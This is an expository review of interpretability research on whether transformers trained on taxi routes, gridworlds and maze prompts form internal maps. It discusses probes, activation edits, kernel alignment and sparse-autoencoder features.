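Edits to the hidden states support this account. In cases of confusion with an illegal move, removing the noise cut the probability of illegal moves by 80%, and strengthening the signal for the true location cut it by 56%. Random edits of the same size had much less effect. Beckmann and colleagues also induced the error in states that had been correct by weakening the location signal and adding noise.

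The stress test is also harder than the training rides, because its origins and destinations are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. The taxi is therefore sometimes still far from its destination late in a ride, with at least 60 moves behind it and 20 to go. These states make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the stress test, but they account for 57.4% of the stress test's illegal moves. The location signal drops sharply in these states. Changing only the destination token to a more distant place also weakens the signal, and it is unclear why its strength should depend on the destination.

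TaxiGPT's vectors overlap more than superposition alone can explain. Their average absolute cosine is 0.073, whereas 4,516 random vectors spread over all 1,600 dimensions would average 0.020, so the network is wide enough for the vectors to overlap less.

### What the incoherence tests measured

Beckmann and colleagues could decode the correct shared intersection from TaxiGPT at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs of routes they checked. This included the 94 pairs that failed the compression test, even though failing seems to show that the model does not recognise when two routes lead to the same place. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The test score fell from 0.983 with destinations one to four moves away to 0.167 with destinations at least 61 moves away, although the model still located both taxis correctly.

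The scoring is very strict for long continuations. A pair passes only if the model gives every token in 30 continuations a probability above 1% after the second route. For the most distant destinations, the median continuation has 85 moves, so a pair must pass about 2,550 checks. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about one in 1,400 moves would lower the score to 0.167. The test therefore measures reliability over a long ride more than recognition of a shared location.

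Location errors don't explain all the failures, however. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's vector at layer 11 after every move and repeated the tests:

| Test | Without help | With the true location added |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

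Editing the model's location at one layer prevented about two thirds of the failures on stress rides, but only a quarter of those on detours and a third of those in the compression test. In the detour test, the evaluator forces the taxi to take the model's least likely legal move three quarters of the time, so the rides are also very unlike the training data. The edit may not fully repair the location, so location errors could cause a larger share of the failures than these figures suggest.

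Both teams' measurements can be correct. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the map by the routes a model accepts, and TaxiGPT does not meet that definition. They also interpreted the false streets as signs of an incoherent internal map, but the intersection and street tests contradict this interpretation for the model trained on random walks. A navigation app based on TaxiGPT would be unreliable either way, but if the problem is losing track of the taxi, more training on long rides might fix it.

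### Training data and training objective

The verdict of incoherence fits the two shortest-path models better. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same tests to them, to TaxiGPT and to two narrower models trained on random walks:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | TaxiGPT (random walks) | Narrow, random walks | Narrow, next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × width | 12 × 768 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 384 | 48 × 384 |
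| Intersections decoded in at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections where teleportation mostly works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Next intersection, by probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Complete sets of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° | 17.6° |
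| Stress rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Destination reached despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |

The noisy shortest-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens in training, compared with TaxiGPT's 4.7 billion, so too little training can't explain its poor map. The kind of route is a likelier cause, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' claim about exploratory data, but the random walks also included about three times as many different rides.

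The shortest-path models still learned a usable goal compass. A taxi on a shortest path mostly moves towards its destination, so the direction from origin to destination is a good guide for much of the ride, even without the taxi's exact location.

The decoding scores also make the shortest-path models look somewhat worse than they are. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe found the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the closest-average method. But teleportation succeeded less often with the probe's directions, 20.5% of the time compared with 35.5%. One possible reason is that the origin, the destination and the number of moves nearly determine where a taxi is on a shortest path. A probe could work out the location from these even if the model did not track it.

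The last model in the table used next-latent prediction, a training objective introduced in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Alongside the usual next-token prediction, a small extra network g learns to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token:

h(t+1) ≈ g(h(t), x(t+1))

Training also adjusts the transformer to reduce g's errors. If both predictions were perfect, one could read the next token from h(t), use g to get the next hidden state, read the following token from that state, and so on. The hidden state would then be a belief state. Ordinary training doesn't require the hidden state to be a belief state, since the transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens. After training, g is no longer needed.

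The paper reports that, on random-walk taxi rides, the new objective raised the share of rides with random detours that were valid from 85% to 95% and the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. The effective number of dimensions in the hidden states fell from 160 to 53. A model trained to predict eight further tokens directly also reached 95% on detours and used 58 dimensions, so most of the improvement may come from predicting further ahead, although that model's compression score was only 0.64.

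In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, next-latent prediction improved the representation of streets most clearly, which fits an objective that rewards predicting where a move leads. The improvement was only one percentage point when detours always took the model's least likely legal move. The model trained with next-latent prediction confused intersections in 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the other narrow model, but it recovered less often (77.4% compared with 91.2%).

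TaxiGPT confused intersections at 1.52% of steps, although its map was about as good as those of the narrow models. Longer training may explain why the narrow models navigated better, since they trained for six passes over the data and TaxiGPT trained for only one.

Predicting several tokens ahead can also introduce errors into a model's map. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a small linear model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. With next-token prediction, it learned only the connections in these routes. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection it had never seen, from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues therefore add losses that tie each prediction to the hidden state the model reaches at that step. Like Vafa and colleagues,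 they attribute the invalid taxi routes to models that fail to encode the street network. Beckmann and colleagues' later results contradict this explanation for TaxiGPT.

### Legal moves first, exact location later

Beckmann and colleagues also trained the narrow next-token model again and tested it at 12 points during training. They measured location at layer 40, the goal compass at layer 43 and legal moves at layer 44, each the best layer in the finished model. During training, the order was reversed:

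| Training updates | Complete sets of legal moves | Compass error | Intersections decoded in at least 90% of visits | In at least 50% of visits | Vectors closest to their own legal-move group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 32.9° | 4% | 20% | 63% |
| 1,500 | 87% | 24.6° | 9% | 44% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 20.5° | 22% | 80% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19.4° | 71% | 100% | 98% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 18.6° | 95% | 100% | 96% |
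| 300,000 | 99% | 18.3° | 100% | 100% | 89% |

During training, the model first groups intersections by their legal moves and then learns to tell them apart within each group. The number of dimensions needed to hold 90% of the variance between intersections grows from 34 after 700 updates to 204 at the end of training. Learning the groups first makes sense for a model trained to predict moves, since a coarse grouping already prevents many errors. The order across layers has a different cause, since the output matrix reads the legal moves at the end of the network.

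However, the gap in training is partly due to how it was measured. Beckmann and colleagues read the legal moves from vectors averaged over many visits, but decoded location from single visits. An average can show the correct legal moves even if the model often doesn't encode its location clearly. After 1,500 updates, the averages gave all the legal moves for 87% of intersections, yet only 3.3% of stress rides avoided illegal moves. The order also comes from a single training run, with measurements at fixed layers, so an earlier layer might have encoded location sooner.

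### Whether grouping by legal moves is a shortcut

Vafa and colleagues later ran fine-tuning experiments on positions along a line and on the board game Othello, where they treated a model's grouping of positions by legal moves as a sign that it lacks a full world model. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct Othello boards, the boards it got wrong often allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. They concluded that such models recover only enough of the board to predict legal moves.

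TaxiGPT shows that such grouping does not rule out a detailed map. Intersections with the same legal moves have vectors that share a part, but the current intersection can still be decoded 99.7% of the time. The fine-tuning test instead measures how a model extends new labels. If two places have similar vectors, a label learned for one tends to spread to the other, even if the model can tell them apart. A model that represents exact locations could therefore still show the bias that Vafa and colleagues measured, because of affordance packing.

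That bias can still hurt a model's performance on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues compared five kinds of network on three new Othello tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces. The networks that scored better in the fine-tuning test also tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, although five networks is a small sample. A taxi model that had to learn which intersections have petrol stations might likewise confuse intersections that allow the same turns.

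Beckmann and colleagues argue that the grouping also helps by making location errors less likely to cause illegal moves. They suggest that this protection may be one reason training preserves the grouping. There is good evidence for the protection, but weaker evidence that it influences training. The grouping appears early, when it directly improves predictions, and then loosens from 98% to 89% as the model learns to locate itself, so the protection may be a useful by-product.

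Research on superposition offers some background but no exact parallel. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, reports that correlated features sometimes merge into one and that features that rarely occur together tend to share a subspace. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts and found that related words form clusters, especially with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Unlike words in a text, two intersections never occur together, because a taxi can only be at one at a time. The grouped intersections instead share the set of moves the model has to predict there.

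Two experiments could settle more of the dispute. Fine-tuning TaxiGPT on random labels for its intersections would show whether labels spread mainly between places with the same legal moves, as they did in Othello. The second experiment would train a taxi model with a penalty on similar vectors within each legal-move group. If the grouping protects the model from making illegal moves when it mistakes its location, the penalized model should make more illegal moves for the same number of location errors.

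## A model that learns a new gridworld or tree maze from its prompt

TaxiGPT could store Manhattan in its weights because the city never changed. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer that must instead learn a different environment from each prompt. The prompt contains a record of exploratory steps and one query place, and the model must output the best move from that place towards a reward. In open grids, the model uses the angle from the query place to the reward to choose its move. In tree mazes, it computes much of the answer at the tokens that record earlier steps, then retrieves it at the token where it chooses the move.

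### Learning from a record of steps

The training method comes from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, who called the result a decision-pretrained transformer. Each training example contains a set D of interactions with one environment, a query state s, and the optimal action a* for that state. Training lowers the loss

loss = −log P(a* | s, D)

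over many environments. The researchers know every training environment, so they can compute a*, but the model receives only the interactions. At test time its weights stay fixed, so anything it learns about a new environment has to be in its hidden states. This is in-context reinforcement learning: the model learns how to act from rewards recorded in its context. Lee and colleagues found that their models could also explore when they gathered their own data and act cautiously when given a fixed dataset, although the training did not explicitly target either behaviour.

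In Fang and Rajan's version, each memory token records where one exploratory step began, the move, where it ended and any reward. The query token holds the location where the model must now act. The model has no positional embeddings, so the input does not mark the order of the steps. The model has to connect two steps by matching the end of one to the start of the other.

The model can identify a place only by its sensory code, a vector that stands for what an animal would perceive there. Each environment has new codes, which serve the same purpose as the new place names in Baumgartner and colleagues' walks. Unlike those names, the codes of nearby grid cells are correlated. Two places with similar codes are probably close together, so the model has some spatial information before it processes any steps. Fang and Rajan tested uncorrelated codes and a six-layer model mainly on the tree mazes,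 so it is less clear how much the grid results depend on the correlation.

The grids have 5×5 places and no obstacles. The tree mazes have seven levels and resemble the branching mazes that researchers use to study rodents. If every junction has two branches, a tree has 127 places, 64 of them dead ends. A grid has many equally short routes between most pairs of places, while a tree has only one route that never doubles back, so different ways of computing a move work well in the two environments.

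### A grid that appears with experience

Fang and Rajan applied PCA to the query token at each layer, with contexts of different lengths. With one step of context, the places show no spatial structure. With 250 steps, they form a grid, which is clearest at layer 2. Training contexts contained at most 200 steps, so the grid also forms when the context is somewhat longer than any in training.

The correlated sensory codes cannot explain this change by themselves, because the codes in a given environment are the same whether the model has read one step or 250. The longer record must also contribute. The model might combine the moves into coordinates, or the query token might absorb the codes of neighbouring places from the memory tokens, which would make neighbours more similar. PCA would show a grid in both cases, as with the mixed vectors in the earlier 4×4 example.

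Comparing environments with different sensory codes gives more information. For this, Fang and Rajan used kernel alignment, the measure that Brenner and colleagues also used to compare their networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced its centred form for comparing neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Stack the vectors for the n places in one environment as the rows of a matrix X, and those for the same places in another environment as the rows of Y.
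2. Compute the similarity matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of places.
3. Centre both matrices, which is equivalent to subtracting the average vector from X and from Y.
4. Compute the cosine between the centred matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

alignment = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Fang and Rajan found that the model aligns the same places across environments, even though those places have different sensory codes in each, so every new environment gets a similar internal layout. They compare this and other features of the model with computations in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

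The score can still be high when a place has different vectors in different environments. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out, kernel alignment does not change when one set of vectors is rotated. Suppose three places in a row have the vectors (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) in one environment and (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1) in another. The two similarity matrices are identical and the alignment is 1, although the two lines are at right angles. A model that only gave neighbouring places similar vectors would also score well, because the same places are neighbours in every 5×5 grid. To show that the model reuses the same axes, a linear probe for x and y would have to work in an environment it was not trained on.

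The score also needs a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated representations can have a high alignment when they have many dimensions and few samples. For random vectors with d dimensions, the expected score is roughly

d / (n + d)

The grid has 25 places and the model's vectors have 512 dimensions. If the activity spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, two unrelated environments would score about 0.95. Hidden states usually vary along far fewer directions, and with 10 directions this baseline would be 0.29. A score of 0.8 could therefore be unremarkable or strong evidence, depending on the number of directions. Gröger and colleagues recommend finding the baseline by shuffling the rows of one matrix many times and recalculating the score each time. Here, that would mean comparing each place in one environment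 with a random place in the other.

### From two locations to an angle

In Fang and Rajan's description, the model navigates the grid by first stitching together neighbouring transitions, then obtaining x and y coordinates, computing the angle to the goal in layer 2, and choosing an action.

Stitching joins transitions that share a location. If one memory token records a move east from A to B and another records a move north from B to C, the code for B appears in both. Attention can match the two tokens and combine their moves, which places C one step east and one step north of A. The model can do this even if the walker made the two moves at different times. If each layer let every token add the path stored in one connecting token at each end, a token would cover three moves after one layer and nine after two. Opposite corners of the grid are eight moves apart, so two layers could in principle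 be enough to connect them.

*Building Spatial World Models from Sparse Transitional Episodic Memories* (He et al., 2026) shows that a model can build a map from separately stored transitions rather than one continuous route. The model can explore new environments and navigate between arbitrary places almost optimally, without further training.

Once the model has coordinates for the query place (x, y) and the goal (g_x, g_y), the angle is

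θ = atan2(g_y − y, g_x − x)

where atan2 is the version of the inverse tangent that distinguishes all four quadrants. For a walker at (1, 0) and a goal at (4, 1), the goal is three steps east and one step north, at an angle of 18° from east. The cosine is 0.95 and the sine is 0.32, so a network that scored east by the cosine and north by the sine would go east. That move is on a shortest path. On an open grid this rule always gives a correct move, and the distance to the goal makes no difference.

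It also never gives an illegal move, because a step towards a place inside the grid cannot leave the grid. A model with this task therefore does not need an affordance code. The Foraging Model has to represent where the edges are because its walkers go in any legal direction, but here the goal already determines the candidate moves.

Fang and Rajan support these steps with probes and attention masking. The probes recover the coordinates and, in layer 2, the angle to the goal. Masking stops chosen tokens from attending to others, which tests whether the model depends on the information that normally passes between them. For stitching, masking gives more direct evidence than probing, because a probe can find coordinates without showing how the model obtained them. But masking blocks everything that passes along a connection, including the sensory codes, so if the model then fails, the failure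 is better evidence that the connection matters than evidence of what it carries.

The gridworld probes also used tasks from the training set. They are good evidence that the model encodes these quantities in the kinds of environments it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it computes them the same way in an entirely new one.

A probe for the angle can also succeed on a layer that encodes only the best moves, because these are closely related to the angle. For example, suppose the layer represented only the next-move distribution, split evenly wherever two moves are equally good. If every pair of places is equally common, a linear probe on those probabilities would predict the cosine and sine of the angle with an R² of 0.92. The angle is still more detailed, since a 5×5 grid allows 48 angles but only eight sets of best moves. A stricter test would use only goals to the north-east. North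 and east are always both correct for these goals, so a probe could tell their angles apart only if the layer encoded more than the best moves.

The PCA plots may also help to separate location from angle, but only if each plot uses a single fixed goal. All places on the same ray from that goal have the same angle, so a pure angle code would put the 25 places on a circle or part of one, and a grid at layer 2 would mean that the layer also keeps location. If the plots average over many goals, an angle code could produce a similar layout. Most goals lie to the east of the western edge and to the west of the eastern edge, so the averaged angle code would look like a map.

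The angle is the same kind of quantity as TaxiGPT's goal compass, but Fang and Rajan describe it as one step in a sequence that starts with two locations. On their account, the model uses the location code to compute this angle, which depends on both the walker and the goal. The angle then determines the move, so action does not simply replace location in the later layers. A researcher who looked only for locations and moves would miss this intermediate step.

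### Routes that the prompt does not contain

If the model computes an angle, it should be able to use routes it hasn't been shown. Fang and Rajan tested this with shortcuts that were missing from the exploratory steps. The model took them more than 60% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

Copying can't fully explain this result, because the shortcuts don't appear in the model's input. The result also fits the angle account, since the direction from one place to another doesn't depend on the route the walker first took. But the correlated sensory codes may have helped, because the model can infer that two places with similar codes are close even when no recorded step connects them. Repeating the test in grids with uncorrelated codes would show how many of the shortcuts the model can find just by stitching moves together.

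### Marked memories in a tree maze

An angle would help little in a tree maze, because two neighbouring dead ends may belong to different branches, and the only path between them can lead back through the root. Fang and Rajan found that the model forms only a coarse map of these mazes and chooses its moves another way.

If neighbouring places had similar vectors, PCA would probably produce a coarse map. On a complete binary tree, the smoothest pattern is positive in one half of the tree, negative in the other and zero at the root. The first component would therefore separate the two halves, and telling apart all the junctions within them would take many more components. A two-dimensional plot can show most of a grid's layout but very little of a tree's.

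The model relies instead on its memory tokens, which mark the recorded steps that lie on the path to the reward. It can find a marked step that starts at the query place and repeat that step's move. If there is none, it moves to the parent node, one level closer to the root.

This rule is correct everywhere in the tree. If the reward is at a dead end in the left half, a walker in the right half has to return to the root first, so the parent move is correct at every junction on the way. The parent move is also correct for a walker in the left half who has taken a wrong turn. The walker has to go down only at places on the path from the root to the reward, and the marked steps begin at those places.

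In a complete seven-level binary tree with the reward at a dead end, the path from the root to the reward includes only six places besides the reward itself. At these six, the model must suppress its default of moving to the parent. At the other 120, moving to the parent is correct, so a model that always moved up would choose correctly at 95% of places and still never reach a reward from the root. Accuracy averaged over all places would therefore hardly reveal whether the marks work. The decisive measure is accuracy at the six places on the path.

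The marks are an action-related code that records which earlier steps would be useful to anyone standing where those steps began, not the walker's next move from the query place. They depend only on the maze and the reward, so the model can compute them without knowing the query. Fang and Rajan describe this as caching, in which the memory tokens store intermediate results as well as raw experience, and the query token retrieves those results when the model has to choose an action.

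Someone who probed only the query token might therefore conclude that the model hardly represents the route. TaxiGPT's look-back window raised a similar problem for location, because the model finds the taxi's current intersection largely by reading the locations stored at earlier tokens. In the tree mazes, if an action-related code seems to appear suddenly in a late layer of the acting token, the model may have computed it earlier at another token and only copied it across.

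### Neither learned values nor a search

Reinforcement learning has two standard explanations for how an agent might choose good actions in these tasks. In value-based learning, the agent estimates how much reward it can expect from each place and moves towards places with higher estimates. In model-based planning, it uses a map to work through possible future steps. Fang and Rajan argue that their model uses neither method in its standard form.

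They can decode something like value from the hidden states, but this is weak evidence for value-based learning. With one reward and no obstacles, the value of a place under the best policy is

V = γ^(d − 1)

where d is the number of moves to the reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value is then just another way of writing the distance. With γ = 0.9 and all pairs of places on a 5×5 grid equally common, a straight line through the distances predicts the values with an R² of 0.99. A model that knew both locations, and had never computed a value, would give nearly the same decoding score.

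Changing the reward would distinguish a code for value from a code for distance to the nearest reward. Doubling the reward doubles every value but leaves the distances unchanged. With two rewards of different sizes, the better destination might be farther away, and the two codes would then lead to different moves.

The architecture does not rule out value-based learning. A common method, temporal-difference learning, repeatedly adjusts the value of a place s after a step to s′ with reward r:

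V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that transformers trained to estimate values can learn to carry out this method as they process a prompt. Xie and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer with standard softmax attention and suitable weights performs a form of these updates layer by layer. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, showed how to construct transformers that carry out methods that also improve the choice of actions, using a simplified, linear form of attention.

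These results show that a transformer can use this method, but they don't establish that this model learned to. It was trained to predict the best move, which didn't require it to estimate values. A simple version of the method is also unlikely because the model has only three layers. If each layer performed one update and all values started at zero, information about the reward would travel back only three moves. In a 5×5 grid, 43% of pairs of places are farther apart than that, and in a complete seven-level tree, two places can be 12 moves apart. The small number of layers doesn't rule the method out, though. If the sensory codes are correlated, an update for one place would also affect places with similar codes, which could spread values faster.

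The evidence against step-by-step planning comes from the query token. If the model planned a route at decision time, that token might be expected to represent the places along the way. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of this and did not find them. In the grid, this agrees with the angle account, because the model can get the next move from the direction of the goal without representing the places in between.

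In the tree, the conclusion depends more on what counts as planning. Together, the marked memory tokens identify the whole path from the root to the reward, which is much the same information a plan would contain. The tests at the query token make a search at the moment of decision less likely, but they don't cover computation in the memory tokens. The more important question is therefore how the model selects the steps to mark. It might trace the path back from the reward, one parent at a time, or use a coarser code to recognise which branch contains the reward.

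Activation patching could test whether the marks control the move. A researcher could remove the mark from the step that leads left at a junction and add it to the step that leads right, without changing the recorded places, moves or reward. If the model uses the marks as described, a walker at that junction should turn right. If neither step is marked, it should go back to the parent.

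## Maze solvers that are given the map in the prompt

The models described so far had to work out a layout or a location from a record of moves. Several groups have instead trained transformers to solve mazes given the whole map in the prompt. The prompt lists every connection between neighbouring places in random order, then names the start and the target, and the model continues with the path.

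In this format, the model doesn't need to compute a location, because each place has its own token, such as (1,3), that refers to the same place in every maze, and the walker is always at the last place in the path. The model does have to work out the route. Each move is written as the name of the next place rather than as a compass direction, so two places allow the same moves only if they connect to the same neighbours, as two dead ends off one junction do. The output layer therefore creates no pressure for the model to form the large clusters seen in the Foraging Model.

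### Reaching the target through the walls

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained two models, hallway and jirpy, on mazes from a software library called maze-dataset. Hallway has six layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and it learned only from corridor mazes, where no place has more than two connections. Jirpy has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and its training mazes had forks. (The appendix swaps the two parameter counts, but the layer sizes confirm these.)

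The table gives the results on new mazes, with 256 mazes of each kind. Tree mazes have forks but no loops.

| Model and maze | Exactly the shortest path | No step through a wall | Ends at the target | First step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway, 6×6 corridors | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| hallway, 6×6 trees | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 67.2% |
| jirpy, 6×6 corridors | 38.7% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
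| jirpy, 6×6 trees | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| jirpy, 6×6 with some loops | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100% | 84.4% |
| jirpy, 7×7 trees | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% | 60.2% |

Hallway follows corridors well. At a random point before the end of a path, it predicted the correct next place 97.3% of the time. It was much less accurate at the first step, where it has to determine which direction along the corridor leads to the target.

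On 7×7 trees, which are larger than the fully connected mazes in its training, jirpy still reached the target almost every time, but at least 69% of its paths passed through a wall to get there. TaxiGPT without its goal compass failed in the opposite way, making legal moves but missing distant destinations.

### A whole maze in one token

After training, coordinate tokens that are closer together on the grid have closer embeddings over short distances. This spatial structure can't reflect the walls of a particular maze, because each token has the same embedding in every maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that the order of the prompt can't explain it either, since the connections are listed in random order. But shuffling the list still leaves the two ends of each connection side by side, and these are always neighbours on the grid. As with place names in ordinary text, this could be enough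 to give neighbouring places similar vectors.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a map of the current maze by training linear probes to predict whether each side of each place has a wall. The probes used only the hidden state at the marker that opens the path. In jirpy, they were most accurate at layer 2 and became less accurate in later layers. Among the models that solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90%, layer 2 was best in four and layer 3 in one. For comparison, a tree-shaped 6×6 maze has 35 of 60 possible connections, so a probe that always predicted walls around the outside and openings everywhere else would be right about 65% of the time.

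A readable map at layer 2 doesn't require much computation. One layer can join the two ends of each connection into a single vector, and the next can average these vectors at the marker. The marker then holds roughly

h ≈ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)/m

where vᵢ is the vector for connection i and m is the number of connections. A 6×6 grid has 60 possible connections and jirpy's vectors have 256 numbers, so each connection can have its own direction for a probe to find. Such an average contains the complete map but not yet a route.

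The map became readable during the part of training when jirpy's performance improved most. That suggests a link, but both could simply have improved as the model learned. Hallway never developed a clear linear map at the marker, and some of the other models solved mazes well without one.

### Valid next steps in the late layers

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also examined the tokens along the path with a tuned lens. This method works like the logit lens, except that it first translates the earlier hidden state into the format of the last layer:

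ĥ = A h + b

where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, and researchers fit the matrix A and vector b so that ĥ is as close as possible to the final hidden state. Each layer has its own translation.

Over 50 generated paths, jirpy's hidden states showed in the early layers that the next token would be a coordinate. After layer 2, the lens gave more probability to connected neighbours than to neighbours behind a wall, and this preference strengthened gradually in later layers. Because the lens is trained, its predictions can also reflect patterns it learned in training, such as that the next place is one of the current place's four neighbours. Only the preference for connected neighbours shows that the hidden state contains information about this maze's walls.

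In the hallway model, an attention head in layer 5 (the last of six, numbered from 0) mostly attends to places one step from the current one along an open path. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it an adjacency head. It also gives some attention to places at longer odd distances along the path. Any path between neighbouring places on a grid has an odd number of steps, so these probably include neighbours behind a wall.

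The head may not need an internal map of the maze, because it could find the current place in the list of connections and read off the place connected to it. In a corridor this nearly determines the next step, since the walker has just come from one of the two neighbours. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not ablate the head, so its importance is uncertain.

The later layers of these maze solvers favour legal moves, as in the Foraging Model and TaxiGPT, even though the maze solvers never had to compute a location first. This supports the explanation that later layers shift towards action because of the prediction task.

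### How a model stores a connection

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) followed up this work with two stronger models, Stan and Terry. Both have six layers, vectors of 512 numbers and about 19 million parameters. Their training mazes were full 5×5 trees and sparser 6×6 mazes.

Each connection in the prompt takes four tokens: a place, a link symbol, the second place and a semicolon. In the first layer, some heads at the semicolon attend to the tokens one and three positions back, which are the two places, so the semicolon's position then holds information about both ends of the connection.

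Stan's attention heads divide the maze's locations by colour, as if the maze were a chessboard. One head mostly collects locations on white squares, while a second, supported by a third, mostly collects those on black squares. The two ends of a connection always have different colours, so separate heads can fetch them without mixing them up.

To find out how the semicolons store connections, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

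f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + b

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at 0. This can separate features that a model stores in superposition, and unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Spies and colleagues used dictionaries of 2,048 features, four times the size of the hidden state. About 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions left the models' paths essentially unchanged.

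They then trained decision trees to predict from the features whether a semicolon followed a particular connection. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result. Patching the first-layer heads also changed the connection features, which suggests that these heads build them.

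### Learned and rotary positional encodings

Spies and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the models receive sequence position. Stan learns a vector for each sequence position and adds it to the token's starting vector, so the residual stream at a semicolon contains both the semicolon's place in the list and its connection. The shared feature may mean that Stan does not fully separate the two.

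Terry uses rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Instead, it rotates the query q, which describes what a token is looking for, and the key k, which describes what another token offers, by angles that depend on their positions. For tokens at positions m and n, the attention score becomes

(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

where R is the rotation. The direct effect of sequence position on the score is therefore only through the distance between the tokens, which suits a head that always looks one or three tokens back.

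| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Positional encoding | learned | rotary |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| First-layer heads that collect connections | 3 | 4 |
| Features for each connection | one specific, one shared | one |

Stan's heads also change behaviour after sequence position 100, where they attend to the tokens five and seven positions back and so collect the previous connection. The list for a 5×5 tree has 24 connections and ends at about position 96, so Stan was probably trained less on later positions. In a larger set of models, only some of those with rotary encoding could solve mazes with longer lists than those in training.

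The evidence on length is fairly strong because it comes from many models, but the evidence on features comes from only one model of each kind, and those two models also have different numbers of heads. Training several pairs of models that differ only in their position encoding would show whether learned positions usually lead to two features.

### Switching connections on and off

The connection features also affect the path. To add a connection that was not in the prompt, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value they had observed, at every semicolon. To remove one, they set its feature to 0. An edit counted as successful if the model then behaved as if the maze had changed, for example by taking a new shortcut. They tested each connection on 200 mazes.

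In Stan, adding a connection to the hidden states worked in 35% of cases, although the intervention changed only the specific feature and not the shared one. All removals failed, but for an unrelated reason, since testing a removal requires a maze with an extra connection and Stan can't handle the longer list. Stan can therefore sometimes use an extra connection when it is added to the hidden states, even though it fails when the same connection makes the prompt longer.

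Spies and colleagues report that adding features generally works better than removing them, and suggest that models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Removing features from Stan failed because of length, so the evidence comes from Terry. The paper plots Terry's success rates without giving the numbers.

The two edits are also unequal. Adding a feature changes every semicolon, while removing a feature usually changes only one semicolon, because the feature was already 0 at the others. Removal also leaves the two place names in the prompt, so later layers could recover the connection from them. A fairer test would add a feature at a single semicolon, or remove a feature and also delete the connection's place names from the hidden states.

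### Why a probe can find a direction that fails as an edit

Earlier attempts to change a maze solver's path with directions from linear probes failed. Spies and colleagues suggest that, in models like Stan, this is because a single probe direction would change both the shared feature and the specific one.

The problem is more general, because the best direction for reading a signal may not be the one in which the model stores it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where s is the signal and n is unrelated activity:

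h = (s + n, n)

The best probe is w = (1, −1), because it cancels n and returns exactly s. But if later layers read only the first number, the signal that matters to them lies along (1, 0). Removing w with the ablation formula gives

h′ = (n + s/2, n + s/2)

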